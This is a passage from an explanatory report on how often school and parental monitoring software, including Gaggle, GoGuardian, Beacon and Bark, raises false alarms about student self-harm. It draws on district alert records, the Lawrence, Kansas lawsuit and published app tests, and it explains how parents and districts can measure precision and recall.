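Improving the model helps more than lowering the threshold. Cambium's oldest system, which relied on word frequencies, found 61% of the alarming answers when it flagged 0.05% of all answers. The newest found 96% with the same number of flags. That is the best result for any classifier discussed here, but it may overstate the system's accuracy. If earlier versions of the software found most of the 1,000 confirmed answers, the test would contain few of the cases that software tends to miss.

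A threshold can also be a minimum number of events. Instagram alerts parents only after a teenager tries several searches about suicide or self-harm within a short time, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). A single search therefore triggers no alert, whether the teenager is working on a school project or is in danger.

### Misread words and harmless ones

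The calculation so far has treated all false alarms as the same kind of mistake. Some are misreadings, as when software takes "That joke really hurt me" for a report of violence. In others, the software interprets the words correctly but nobody is in danger. According to the AI Incident Database, a 13-year-old in Tennessee was arrested over a message that Gaggle flagged as a threat but that was reportedly a joke.

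Better classifiers and more careful reviewers can remove misreadings. They can do much less about jokes, quotations and old troubles, because the text often doesn't show whether the child is in danger now, and someone has to ask. If a perfect reader of English flagged 900 messages that mention wanting to die, and 300 came from children in danger, precision would be one third, and better language understanding would not raise it. For the same reason, the reviewers in the invented district could probably remove 90% of false flags only if most of those flags were misreadings.

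Researchers face this problem when they label their data. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), some of a model's false positives were hospital notes about an earlier episode of self-harm, or about suicidal thoughts without any act. The model had detected real self-harm language, but the labelling rules excluded those cases.

A count of wrong alerts can also be too high. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a system that caught 90% of the posts from a suicide forum but also flagged about 23% of the posts that counted as safe. The study labelled posts by forum, and the "safe" ones came from forums about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, so some of the people wrongly flagged may have been in serious distress. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification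 models a risk group?*, make a similar argument about Norwegian adolescents. They suggest that teenagers whom a model wrongly classes as having attempted suicide may be at high risk later, and are better described as "true alarms". However, their model used detailed information about the teenagers' lives, and an alert about one sentence contains much less.

The strictest standard would count an alert as right only if the child would otherwise have attempted suicide. By that standard almost all alerts are false alarms, a problem psychiatrists have also had for decades when predicting suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the predictions of high suicide risk were false positives, and more than half of the suicides happened in the low-risk group. Prediction is even harder over shorter periods. *Suicide risk assessment* estimates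 that among patients just out of psychiatric hospital, there are about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, and 4,600 or more over a single day. A school should therefore judge its software by whether it finds children who need help, and be suspicious of any claim to predict suicide.

### Whether one life justifies any number of false alarms

Companies that alert parents openly defend false alarms. OpenAI says that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, but that this is better than staying silent. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on software that checks chatbot conversations, argues that a false positive means a person has to take a second look, while a miss means losing "the thing the screen exists to protect".

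The disagreement is over how many false alarms one caught case is worth. Nobody wants to accept an unlimited number, because the threshold would then be zero and the school would receive an alert about all 90 million items. Medical statisticians have a way to make the answer explicit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because at a 20% risk there are four unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found.

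The same reasoning applies to a school. In the invented district without reviewers, there are 111 false flags for each real one, so acting on all of them makes sense only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. With reviewers, the figure is about 12. For a school that thinks a miss is 50 times as bad, the unreviewed alerts do more harm than good and the reviewed ones are worthwhile. This assumes every real alert leads to help. If only one in ten does, a miss must be about 117 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on the reviewed alerts, so the same school should reject them.

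There is serious evidence that very low precision can be acceptable. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, modelled a system that identifies American adults at high risk of suicide for follow-up by their doctors. If the follow-up was an appointment, a safety plan and some phone calls, the system was cost-effective even when only 0.8% of the flagged patients would have attempted suicide. If it was a course of therapy costing over a thousand dollars, the threshold was 1.7%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, make the general point that low precision may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the help has other benefits.

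The invented district's 0.9% measures something different from the percentage in this test, although it seems to pass. Ross and colleagues counted patients who would attempt suicide, whereas the district counts messages that show real danger, and most of the people who write them would never make an attempt. The Ross model's only costs for a false positive are the appointment, the follow-up and the patient's time, and it relies on trials in which follow-up calls reduced attempts by 17%. A doctor's phone call is private, but the American Academy of Pediatrics warns that school alerts may bring police contact for students of colour or force LGBTQ students to reveal their identity to their families. Either outcome makes a false alarm far more harmful than a second look.

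Staff time is easier to estimate. If each alert takes 15 minutes, the 9,800 reviewed alerts in the first case take about 2,400 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs. The load can be far lighter. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told reporters of receiving three or four Gaggle alerts a month (Fortune, 2025). At that rate, reviewing alerts takes too little time to be a strong objection to the software.

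When staff get more alerts than they can check, false alarms can keep children from getting help. Suppose the district's staff can properly check 1,000 alerts a year. If they receive 9,800 and can't tell which ones matter, they will reach about 80 of the 770 real cases among them. Suppose instead that a stricter classifier catches only half of the 900 real cases but has a false positive rate of 0.001%. After review, the school gets about 520 alerts. Staff can check them all and reach about 430 children, roughly five times as many, even though the software misses more cases.

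The software marks the most urgent alerts so that staff can open those first, but this helps only if the ranking is good. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared OpenAI's moderation filter with a psychiatrist's ratings of 516 posts from a suicide forum. The filter separated low from high severity well but put too many posts in the most severe category, so passive thoughts of death could look as urgent as an actual plan. A general language model did better at the task when its instructions defined each severity level in clinical terms. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using their data to project alert volumes, because they did not choose the posts at random and deliberately collected more from under-represented severity levels.

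*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a team that ran automated checks on an educational AI system's answers. False alarms were wasting its analysts' time, so the team chose a shorter list of flagged cases, but it required the most important checks to catch every one of the worst cases in its tests. A school has more reason to worry about missed cases, because the team was not looking for children in danger and other safeguards were running.

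The argument that monitoring is worthwhile if it saves one life has some force in the hypothetical district. At 10 suicides per 100,000 students a year, the district would lose one student to suicide each year on average. Many parents would accept 9,000 needless conversations with a kind counsellor to prevent that death, but far fewer would accept 9,000 police visits. A school can therefore use a low threshold for alerts that lead to a quiet question from someone the child knows, and require much higher precision before anyone calls the police.

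## What school districts' alert records show

A district that already uses monitoring software can count its false alarms instead of estimating them, because each alert leaves a record and staff often find out whether the child was in danger. Reporters and campaigners have obtained such records from a few American districts under open-records laws. These records are the best public evidence of how the products perform in ordinary use, but most leave out the most important detail, how each case ended.

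### How to measure false alarms from a log

A parent or reporter should ask for one row per alert, showing the date, the seller's category and urgency rating, the kind of item (an essay, an email, a photo, a search), the school, what staff concluded, and whether the software blocked or deleted the item. Replacing each student's name with a code number makes it possible to count students as well as alerts. The records should also show when anyone changed the settings, how many students the software covered, and how many items it scanned.

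Whoever sorts the alerts should define the categories before reading any. Suppose that of 100 alerts, 30 concern a student who needed help, 10 concern a past problem or someone else's problem, 45 are harmless, and 15 are unclear. Precision is then between 30% and 45%, or between 40% and 55% if the school counts the past and second-hand problems as real. Dropping the unclear cases would hide that uncertainty. A random sample of 100 alerts estimates precision to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5.

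School staff are usually the best judges because they can talk to the child, but they make mistakes. A principal may close a case as a nonissue because a frightened student denied everything. A district that has just defended its contract in public may count doubtful alerts as real. Two people should therefore sort the same sample separately, including at least one who had no part in buying the software.

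A district can calculate precision from a log that records the outcome of each alert. To estimate the false positive rate, it also needs to get the total number of items scanned from the seller. That total approximates the number of harmless items because nearly everything scanned is harmless. Recall is harder to calculate because the log doesn't include the children the software missed.

A school can roughly estimate recall from the crises it learned about in other ways. If friends, parents and teachers reported 40 students in crisis last year, and the software had already sent alerts about 10 of them, the software caught a quarter of the crises that people noticed. It may have done better or worse on the crises nobody noticed.

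### Lawrence, Kansas

The Lawrence school district began using Gaggle in November 2023. The Associated Press (AP) later obtained the district's alert data through a public records request, and Lurye (2025) reported the results in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Student homework caused over 200 of these false alarms, about one in six of all alerts.

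That leaves a little over 400 alerts that officials thought were about something real. The article does not define "nonissue", and the result depends heavily on the definition. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*, Gaggle sorts what it finds into three levels. It records "violations" such as swearing without sending an alert. It labels non-urgent alerts "Questionable Content" and urgent ones "Potential Student Situation". The table applies two standards to the Lawrence figures.

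| What counts as a correct alert | Period | Correct alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School officials did not call it a nonissue | Ten months | A little over 400 of about 1,200 | About 35% |
| Gaggle put it in its most urgent class | First four weeks | 9 of 188 | 4.8% |
| Gaggle put it in its most urgent class | First eight months | 28 of about 1,000 | 2.8% |

The last row uses figures from the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, reported in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved*. He said in July 2024 that Gaggle had flagged 260,000 items and the district had acted on 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 were probably the alerts the district received, since the AP counted alerts arriving at about the same rate.

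Officials also say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They may be repeating a label that Gaggle's staff applied before anyone at the school had investigated, because the number is close to the 28 urgent alerts, and Gaggle defines urgent items as those that reveal "an imminent threat". The urgent class also covers pornography and harmful family situations. If schools did confirm a few dozen emergencies among the 1,200 alerts, that would be a strong argument for the software.

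One early alert could count as a success or a failure. On 1 December 2023, Gaggle detected threatening language in a student's email account, and Free State High School went into a brief lockdown. Officials then determined that nobody had made a threat, and the district announced that the system had "worked as intended". Safe2Tell (2024), a tip line in Colorado, uses a similarly generous standard. It counted 94.8% of its 2023–24 reports as valid, but it defines a valid report as one that requires a response and that the sender made in order to help, so a friend's mistaken worry could qualify.

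The district did have a reason to prefer Gaggle. Its older keyword filter, which kept running alongside Gaggle, produced 546,572 detections in Gaggle's first four weeks, most of them false according to a district spokesperson. Gaggle recorded 408 in the same weeks, but the two counts are hard to compare because Gaggle may have discarded many items before counting. If Lewis's 260,000 were Gaggle's raw flags, Gaggle flagged about a twentieth as many items per week as the old filter, which would still be a large improvement.

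False alarms on homework are harder to fix. In July 2024 the school board member Yolanda Franklin asked whether, for $53,000 a year, the district could "fine tune it so that every class that has a project is not flagged", according to The Budget's *School board renews AI surveillance software for $53,000* (2024). The Budget is the student newspaper of Lawrence High School, and several of its editors campaigned against Gaggle. A log that recorded the kind of item flagged would show which classes cause the most false alarms. But exempting a class's folder would also stop the software from catching a cry for help in an essay.

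In one photography class, Gaggle mistook students' pictures for nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, but students who had copies on their own devices could show that the alerts were wrong. Administrators could not see the flagged images, according to a student account that EFF quotes, so without those copies nobody could have checked whether the alerts were right.

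District officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Alerts from before and after the change need separate analysis because they come from what is in effect a different product. A larger share of correct alerts would be good news if the software still flagged as many real cases. If it flagged fewer, it might be missing children it used to catch. Lurye gives no figures for before and after the change.

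A monitoring tool can correctly flag a message and still fail the student who sent it. When student journalists tested Gaggle, one emailed a teacher as if in crisis and used the word "suicide". Gaggle intercepted the email and sent it to its reviewer and then to the school administration, but the teacher never received it. This would look like a success in a log, but a student in a real crisis would have thought that a trusted adult had ignored them. One of the editors said administrators then told them to stop testing.

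### Vancouver, Washington

Lawrence's data show the number of alerts, but a joint investigation by *The Seattle Times* and the AP also counted the students flagged in Vancouver Public Schools. The Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) reports that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of the district's enrolment, in the year from October 2023. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the alerts concerned about one in four students.

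More than 1,000 of the documents were flagged for suicide, and nearly 800 for threats of violence. The reporters found many serious alerts and many false ones, including one for an essay about the importance of consent and another for a goofy chat between friends. They did not estimate the share of each. Bryn Foster, a sophomore at the arts school, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe, but "it can be a bit much".

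A rate of 10% does not prove that most alerts were wrong. In the national survey mentioned earlier, 18.8% of high school students had seriously considered attempting suicide, so one student in ten could well need help, though Gaggle may have flagged the wrong ones. The arts school's rate could mean that its students are more distressed or that they write more fiction. Outcomes broken down by school would help show which. If the school's alerts were real as often as those elsewhere, its students probably do need more help. If a much smaller share were real, the software is probably reacting to creative work.

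The reporters could read the alerts only because of a security failure. They had asked what type of content Gaggle flagged, and the district sent records with links to Gaggle's screenshots. The links needed no password, so the reporters gained access to almost 3,500 student documents with the names left in. Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak. The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, and says the links must work without one until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night.

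A request for alert records should therefore exclude names and live links. Deleting the name column isn't enough to hide students' identities, because a diary entry can identify its author. An independent reader could instead sort a sample of the alerts in the district's offices and publish only the totals.

### Whether a false alarm can still help

School officials in Vancouver defend alerts that turn out to be false. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at Skyview High School, said that an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before and "build that relationship". A teenager who writes a dark story and isn't in danger may still be glad to know a counsellor. If so, it would be a mistake to count every nonissue entirely against the software.

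Schools can't test this claim with the outcome column, because it ends with the verdict "nonissue". For each false alarm, they could also record whether the counsellor discovered a need the school had not known about and whether the student came back voluntarily that term. They would also need a comparison group, since a counsellor who talks to any teenager for twenty minutes will sometimes discover a problem. Counsellors could invite some randomly chosen students without alerts to the same kind of talk.

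If both groups needed help equally often, the software would be a poor way to choose whom to meet. Vancouver pays Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of one extra counsellor, who could meet students without waiting for an alert. If the students with false alarms needed help more often, Pierce would have a good argument, though the alerts would be finding vulnerable children by accident. An anonymous survey should also ask students whether they would write as openly again, because a conversation the counsellor finds useful might feel like an interrogation to the student.

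No district seems to have made this comparison. In Durham, North Carolina, which piloted Gaggle in 2021, surveys showed that most staff members found it helpful, but staff can't report what students thought of it. The conversation is also not always private, because the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, according to a Vancouver counsellor who asked not to be named. The counsellor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a way around it once they know it is flagging them.

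### EFF's analysis of GoGuardian flags

In 2022 and 2023, EFF asked school districts for records of the web pages that GoGuardian had flagged and the words that triggered each flag. Maass, Barnett and Kelley report in *GoGuardian* that they chose 27 districts of different regions and sizes, partly to compare California with states that had restricted content about race and LGBTQ people. Eight districts, fewer than a third, sent datasets, and two more sent partial records.

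GoGuardian then told EFF that it had updated its keyword list, so EFF asked the eight districts again. Only three provided full datasets this time: Alvord and Lake Travis in Texas, and Imperial in California. Each row listed a web address, a time, the keywords and how often they appeared. Some files were incomplete because GoGuardian apparently could not export more than 10,000 rows at once.

The Imperial data are the most useful because the number of flags can be compared with enrollment. GoGuardian flagged 9,387 page visits in six days in a district of about 4,400 students, or about two per student. About 2,400 of these visits were to YouTube, about 2,000 were to pages hosting games that get around school filters, and 44 were to the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Just over a hundred searches were clearly related to drugs, and some of those were about the risks of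 marijuana or the film *Cocaine Bear*. EFF found no direct reference to suicide apart from a song title.

Many flags came from words the student never saw. GoGuardian's keyword tool searches a page's underlying code, and it flagged a National Archives page showing the U.S. Constitution because the code contained the titles of two books. The company acknowledges in its help pages that the tool creates "often times innocuous noise". In Lake Travis, the word "colon" triggered more than 900 flags in February and March 2023, on pages about punctuation, anatomy and Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish name is Cristóbal Colón.

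EFF concludes that most of the flagged sites were unobjectionable. The examples make this easy to believe, but Maass and colleagues give no overall error rate or rules for sorting pages, and don't report having a second reader check the judgements. EFF campaigns against this software and did not choose the districts at random. It has not published the data, for fear of exposing students, but offers to consider requests from researchers and journalists who want to verify the findings.

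Most of the Imperial data also come from a web-filtering tool that matches keywords and was never meant to diagnose a child. A useless entry on its list of flagged pages wastes some of an administrator's time, but a mistaken self-harm alert can send someone to a family's door. The Imperial figures are therefore very weak evidence about GoGuardian's suicide alerts.

EFF also obtained a few records from GoGuardian's machine-learning products. One product, Smart Alerts, reports a page when its model is at least 50% confident that the page is explicit. If that confidence were a reliable estimate, at least half of the alerts would be right. But of the dozens of alerts from Alvord, only two seemed to EFF to involve explicit content, and a few others correctly identified searches about suicide. The false alarms included an online calculator and a search for the name of Jamie Foxx's wife.

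Beacon did much better in Union County, Florida, than Gaggle did in Lawrence. Union County supplied a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, and most came from searches that were plainly about suicide, such as "how to kill yourself". The errors included a student looking for a crossword synonym for "Western Necktie", for which the puzzle site's answer was "noose". Alvord's only Beacon alert was for the search "drive to die", which leads mostly to zombie driving games. Judging by the wording of the searches, Beacon's precision in Union County was above half, but with so few alerts the figure could easily be off by twenty points, and the records don't include what counsellors learned from the students.

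### Comparing districts

Few other districts have released figures with a denominator. The table sets those that exist beside the Lawrence and Vancouver results.

| District and product | Period | Count | Students covered | What is known about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Gaggle | Ten months | More than 1,200 alerts | Not reported with the alerts | Almost two-thirds nonissues |
| Vancouver, Gaggle | One year | Nearly 2,200 students | About 22,000 | None published |
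| Owasso, Oklahoma, Gaggle | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, 281 for suicide | Not reported with the alerts | None published |
| Polk County, Florida, Gaggle | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts | More than 100,000 | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |
| Imperial, GoGuardian keyword flags | Six days | 9,387 page visits | About 4,400 | EFF's reading of the pages |

In Vancouver, about 100 of every 1,000 students had an alert in a year. In Polk County, Florida, there was about one alert per 1,000 students a year. These figures can't be used to compare student safety, because Polk's covers only the alerts that its school safety programme received, which were probably the serious ones, while Vancouver's includes alerts triggered by essays and short stories. A seller could choose either figure to suit its argument, so a district should ask how the alerts were counted before comparing a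 figure with its own.

Owasso has used Gaggle since 2016. Officials there said they believe it has saved lives, but they don't track how well it works. They may be right, but a district can't check that belief against years of saved alerts if it didn't record how they turned out.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Lawrence had not evaluated its software either. When Budington asked the district in 2024 for any audit of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias, it replied that it had none (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). The closest record it had was a summary of the number and categories of alerts. The district forwarded the questions to Gaggle, which declined to answer them fully, citing intellectual property concerns.

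Gaggle instead cited a survey in which users said their safety platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. In a district of 10,000 students, that would mean 25 suicides prevented every year, when the national rate would predict about one suicide a year.

That autumn Suzana Kennedy, a student journalist, asked the district for records about Gaggle, and weeks passed without an answer. According to the complaint she later joined, Gaggle was blocking the district's emails to her because of words in the records she had requested. The media lawyer Kautsch (2025), in the column *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*, cites this as an example of the software blocking public access to information about itself.

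Kennedy and eight other current and former students sued the district in federal court in August 2025. They allege that Gaggle searched every student's files without suspicion, in violation of the Fourth Amendment, and interfered with their speech and journalism, in violation of the First. The district denies wrongdoing. Kautsch expects the outcome to depend largely on whether the monitoring was closely enough related to student safety to justify the intrusion. If so, the number of alerts that identified a child in danger would be central evidence for either side.

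In October 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss much of the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it was now using ManagedMethods, a similar product. The district had not announced the change, and the school board had not voted on it. According to a district memo, ManagedMethods monitors only Google accounts, for self-harm, violence and inappropriate images. Because the software is different, Lawrence's false alarm rate under Gaggle can't be assumed to apply to ManagedMethods.

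On 30 October two student journalists requested contracts, invoices, configuration records and messages about the two products. Kansas law gives an agency three business days to hand over the records, explain a delay or refuse with reasons. The Budget (2026) reports that the district acknowledged the requests and three months later quoted a fee of $12,815, including lawyers' time at $200 an hour. A local news site that made its own request received a similar quote, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment*. The fee fell to nearly $1,500 when the site narrowed its request.

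Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled on 8 April 2026 that the district had violated the open-records law. She also ruled that the district's change of software did not end the case, writing that the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior" apart from switching products, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. But she removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, and dismissed the graduates' claims for a court order against monitoring that no longer affected them.

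She gave the district until 13 April to explain in detail what it had searched, what it would release and what it was withholding. Eleven minutes before the deadline, the district's lawyers wrote that they had found nearly 27,000 items that might be relevant. The first 1,800 or so documents arrived the next evening, marked confidential although no court had ordered that, and contained student email addresses that the district had failed to remove. As in Vancouver, the mistake supports the district's argument that such records need careful review, but the district had had five months to review them.

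In June, Judge Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, had testified that the district delayed because of concern for student privacy, the size of the requests and uncertainty about the lawsuit. Vratil answered that the law lets agencies remove sensitive information and object to unreasonable burdens, and that the district had done neither in time. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" and pointed to evidence that officials were trying to manage public perception, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

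On 27 July she rejected the district's objections to the lawyers' rates and hours and ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026). The total is almost nine times the fee the district had tried to charge the students.

None of these rulings decides whether the monitoring is constitutional or how often the alerts are right. The jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027 and last eight to ten days. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reported at the end of September that the trial was still scheduled for January.

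Lawrence is unusual mainly because the students had lawyers. Several of the 27 districts EFF approached never replied, and a handful refused, citing privacy or security. The Knight First Amendment Institute announced another lawsuit, over a Texas school district's monitoring records, in *Knight Institute and SMU Law Clinic Seek Immediate Release of Records*. A district can avoid such disputes by requiring the seller, in the contract, to provide an anonymised log with outcomes and totals.

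## Testing family monitoring apps and chatbot alerts to parents

A school district can study a year of alerts, but one family receives too few for meaningful statistics. Parents can instead run a planted test, writing messages with known content and recording which ones the software flags. Unlike a district's alert log, a planted test shows misses as well as false alarms. But invented messages may be much easier to classify than what children really write.

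### What the app can see

Before sending test messages, a tester should find out which ones the classifier can receive. Bark scans more than 30 apps and platforms, but what it reads in each one depends on the phone. Bark lists its coverage app by app, and Bark (2025) announced the addition of ChatGPT.

| Service | Android phone | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | Text messages, Stories and searches | Nothing |
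| Instagram | Text of direct messages, and searches | No direct messages |
| Discord | Text chats | No text chats |
| WhatsApp | Text messages | Text messages and images |
| ChatGPT | Text chats | Nothing |

The list of supported apps doesn't show some of the gaps in Bark's coverage. Bark monitors private messages on Reddit but not its newer Chats, and it covers Messenger Kids but not the ordinary Messenger. It also checks the lyrics of songs the child has recently played on Spotify, so a sad album could set off an alert even if the child has written nothing. In *What Bark Monitors*, a post on the company's blog, Scovell (2024) blames the platforms' privacy rules for the gaps. She writes that rivals that promise to monitor Snapchat on an iPhone use unsafe methods such as jailbreaking, which removes the phone's built-in restrictions.

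Other apps have different gaps. BrightCanary advertises real-time alerts about everything the child types, but an app that reads only what the child types would miss what a bully sends.

The type of phone also limits how fast an alert can arrive. Bark scans an Android phone continuously. It scans an iPhone through a program on the family's computer, and only while the phone is at home on the same Wi-Fi, according to Bark's *Monitoring iOS Devices*. By default, these scans are three to six hours apart (Bark's *iPhone and iPad monitoring*). If a child writes a message on an iPhone at school at nine in the morning and comes home at four, the parents can't receive an alert for at least seven hours.

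### Planting the messages

The tester should use a spare phone and new accounts, with adults playing the child and the friend. The tester should not plant self-harm messages on a school account, because they could prompt a police wellness check that the family might not be able to call off in time.

About half the messages should be ones the software ought to ignore. The tester decides the correct result for each message before sending it, because it is easy to excuse the software's mistakes afterwards.

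| Kind of message | Invented example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "I want to hurt myself tonight" | Alert |
| Hint | "You can have my guitar, I won't need it" | Alert |
| Slang | "I just want to unalive myself" | Alert |
| Joke | "This maths homework is killing me" | No alert |
| Quoted lyrics | A verse about death, with the song's title | No alert |
| Harmless look-alike | "I have to cut two minutes from my speech" | No alert |

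Bark's classifier uses the surrounding conversation, so a single sentence in an empty chat is an unnatural test. Each planted message should be placed among about twenty ordinary ones, with a friend replying. The tester also has to keep the same settings throughout, because Bark lets parents choose a sensitivity for each type of alert and a change applies only from then on, according to Bark's *How to adjust the sensitivity of alerts*.

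To measure delay, the tester records when each message was sent, because the time on the alert may be when Bark scanned the message (Bark's *What to do when you want to learn more about an alert*). The tester can also resend, every day, one direct message that has already triggered an alert. If it triggers no alert, the monitoring has probably stopped, perhaps because the phone withdrew a permission. In that case the classifier never saw that day's other messages, so missed alerts for them don't measure its accuracy, though the family still needs to know how often monitoring stops.

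A home test uses too few messages to measure an app's error rate precisely. An app that flags all ten direct messages could still be missing about a quarter of such messages, and one that flags all 50 could be missing 6%. An app that ignores 50 harmless look-alikes could still flag up to 6% of similar messages. At that rate, a teenager who sends 100 messages a day would set off six false alarms daily. The real rate would be lower, since most messages are easier to classify than look-alikes, but this test can't show how much lower. Parents can get a better estimate by leaving the app on a phone in ordinary use for a month and judging every alert together with the child.

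### Published tests of Bark and its rivals

The review site Security.org gives Bark a score of 97%. Its review, *Bark Parental Control App Review and Pricing in 2026* (Petrino), describes several weeks of testing on Android devices and iPhones. The team used fake accounts to simulate explicit language, references to self-harm, bullying and messages from unknown adults. Bark identified the worrying content in 97% of the tests "with only a few false positives".

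Petrino does not say how many tests there were. The smallest number that can produce 97% is 29, with one miss, and in that case Bark's true miss rate on similar messages could be as high as 18%. The review also doesn't give the number of harmless messages, so "a few" false positives might be 1% of them or half. The 97% is at best the share that Bark caught of the messages the team wrote to be caught, so a parent can't use it to estimate how many alerts on a real phone will be wrong.

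Petrino also writes in the review that Bark monitors Snapchat on iPhones through uploaded screenshots, but Bark says on its blog that it can't monitor Snapchat on iPhones at all.

Elsa's *Bark Review 2026*, a post on AirDroid's website, describes a more detailed test on two Android phones in September 2026. AirDroid sells a competing parental control app and discloses this. Testers staged conversations about alcohol and other risky subjects. On both phones, Bark sent alerts about the Snapchat and WhatsApp conversations 35 to 40 minutes after they took place. It sent none about the Instagram conversations, although the testers repeated them, the phones were reporting normally to Bark, and the sensitivity for alcohol was at its highest.

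Elsa's team also saw two clear false alarms. Bark classified both the website of Norton Family, another parental control product, and a screenshot containing the word "sex" as sexual content. Some alerts showed a snippet that gave a different impression from the whole conversation.

The post does not give the number of messages either. Its results table lists six combinations of app and phone, and four of them produced an alert. Since the Instagram misses concerned alcohol, they don't show whether Bark would miss a message about suicide. AirDroid benefits when readers lose confidence in Bark, and the post recommends AirDroid's app in several places. But Elsa reports results that favour Bark, and warns that the Instagram misses may be specific to the test set-up. The experiment is more useful than the 97% figure because anyone with two Android phones could repeat it.

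All About Cookies, a site that reviews security products, last tested Bark in July 2025 on a single Samsung phone. Its testers got alerts after searching for OnlyFans, a site known for sexual content, but none after searching for topics such as cyberbullying and anxiety. The missing alerts are not clearly a failure, because a child who looks up anxiety is usually not in danger, and the testers hadn't defined which searches should trigger an alert. The site's *Bark Review 2026* reports trouble getting alerts to trigger in several rounds of testing, yet it praises the app's accuracy and rates it 4.7 out of 5.

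The scoring method partly explains the high rating. All About Cookies' *How We Test, Rate, and Review Parental Control Software* bases only 15% of the score on content monitoring, so an app could fail every alert test and still score well. The review also has "Get Bark" buttons. Sites like this commonly earn a commission when readers subscribe through their links, which gives them a reason to recommend some product.

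In November 2026 AirDroid compared five apps on conversations with chatbots, again on one Android phone. Elsa, in *Best Parental Control Apps for Monitoring AI Chatbots (2026 Tested)*, ranked AirDroid first. It sent alerts within five seconds when words the testers had chosen, such as "hurt", appeared in ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI. This shows that the software can match words, but the post describes no harmless messages containing them, such as "That joke really hurt me", which would presumably trigger an alert just as quickly. Bark detected sensitive topics in ChatGPT but sometimes left out part of the context. Qustodio, which added alerts for ChatGPT in September 2026, captured a long exchange about bullying in full but did not flag a question about getting round restrictions.

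Consumer organisations and academics have done much less testing of family monitoring apps and chatbot alerts. The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest gave good marks to only two of nine parental control programs, according to klicksafe's *Stiftung Warentest*, but an overall mark doesn't show how often alerts are wrong. Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"*, note that safety features on social media often lack any public evaluation. They report classifier accuracy of 87% for sexual messages and 82% for cyberbullying in their own tool, which lets teenagers upload their private messages and check them for risks. Makers of commercial apps for parents could publish similar figures.

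Bark's help page *Alert accuracy* gives no figure for how accurate its alerts are. It says that the AI has been improving since 2015 and asks parents to report false positives and missed alerts. Those reports would help Bark correct mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate what share of concerning messages Bark catches, because parents seldom learn about the ones it missed.

Testing more messages would not solve a problem that all these reviews share. The testers wrote most of their messages to be caught, but distressed teenagers often hint. The caregivers in InvisibleBench also hinted, and chat models missed most of their masked crisis statements. The reviewers also set up their phones carefully and knew when to look for an alert. In daily life, an app can stop working for days without anyone noticing. Elsa's team repeatedly received warnings that Bark's protection had failed on both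 phones.

### The 2021 study of Bark's school alerts

In a peer-reviewed study in *JAMA Network Open*, Sumner and colleagues, who work at Bark and the CDC, identified 227 students with severe self-harm alerts from Bark and compared their earlier online activity with their classmates'. They used emails, documents and web browsing from school accounts and devices between July 2019 and May 2020, but no data from personal phones.

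For each of the 227, the researchers chose five students without a severe alert, 1,135 in total. The five attended the same school as the student with the alert, came under monitoring on the same day, had sent a similar number of emails (within 25%) and were about as active in Google Drive and Chrome. Matching on activity matters because students who write more give the software more to flag. The researchers then calculated the share of each student's activity before the date of the severe alert that Bark had flagged in eight categories, such as cyberbullying, profanity and depression.

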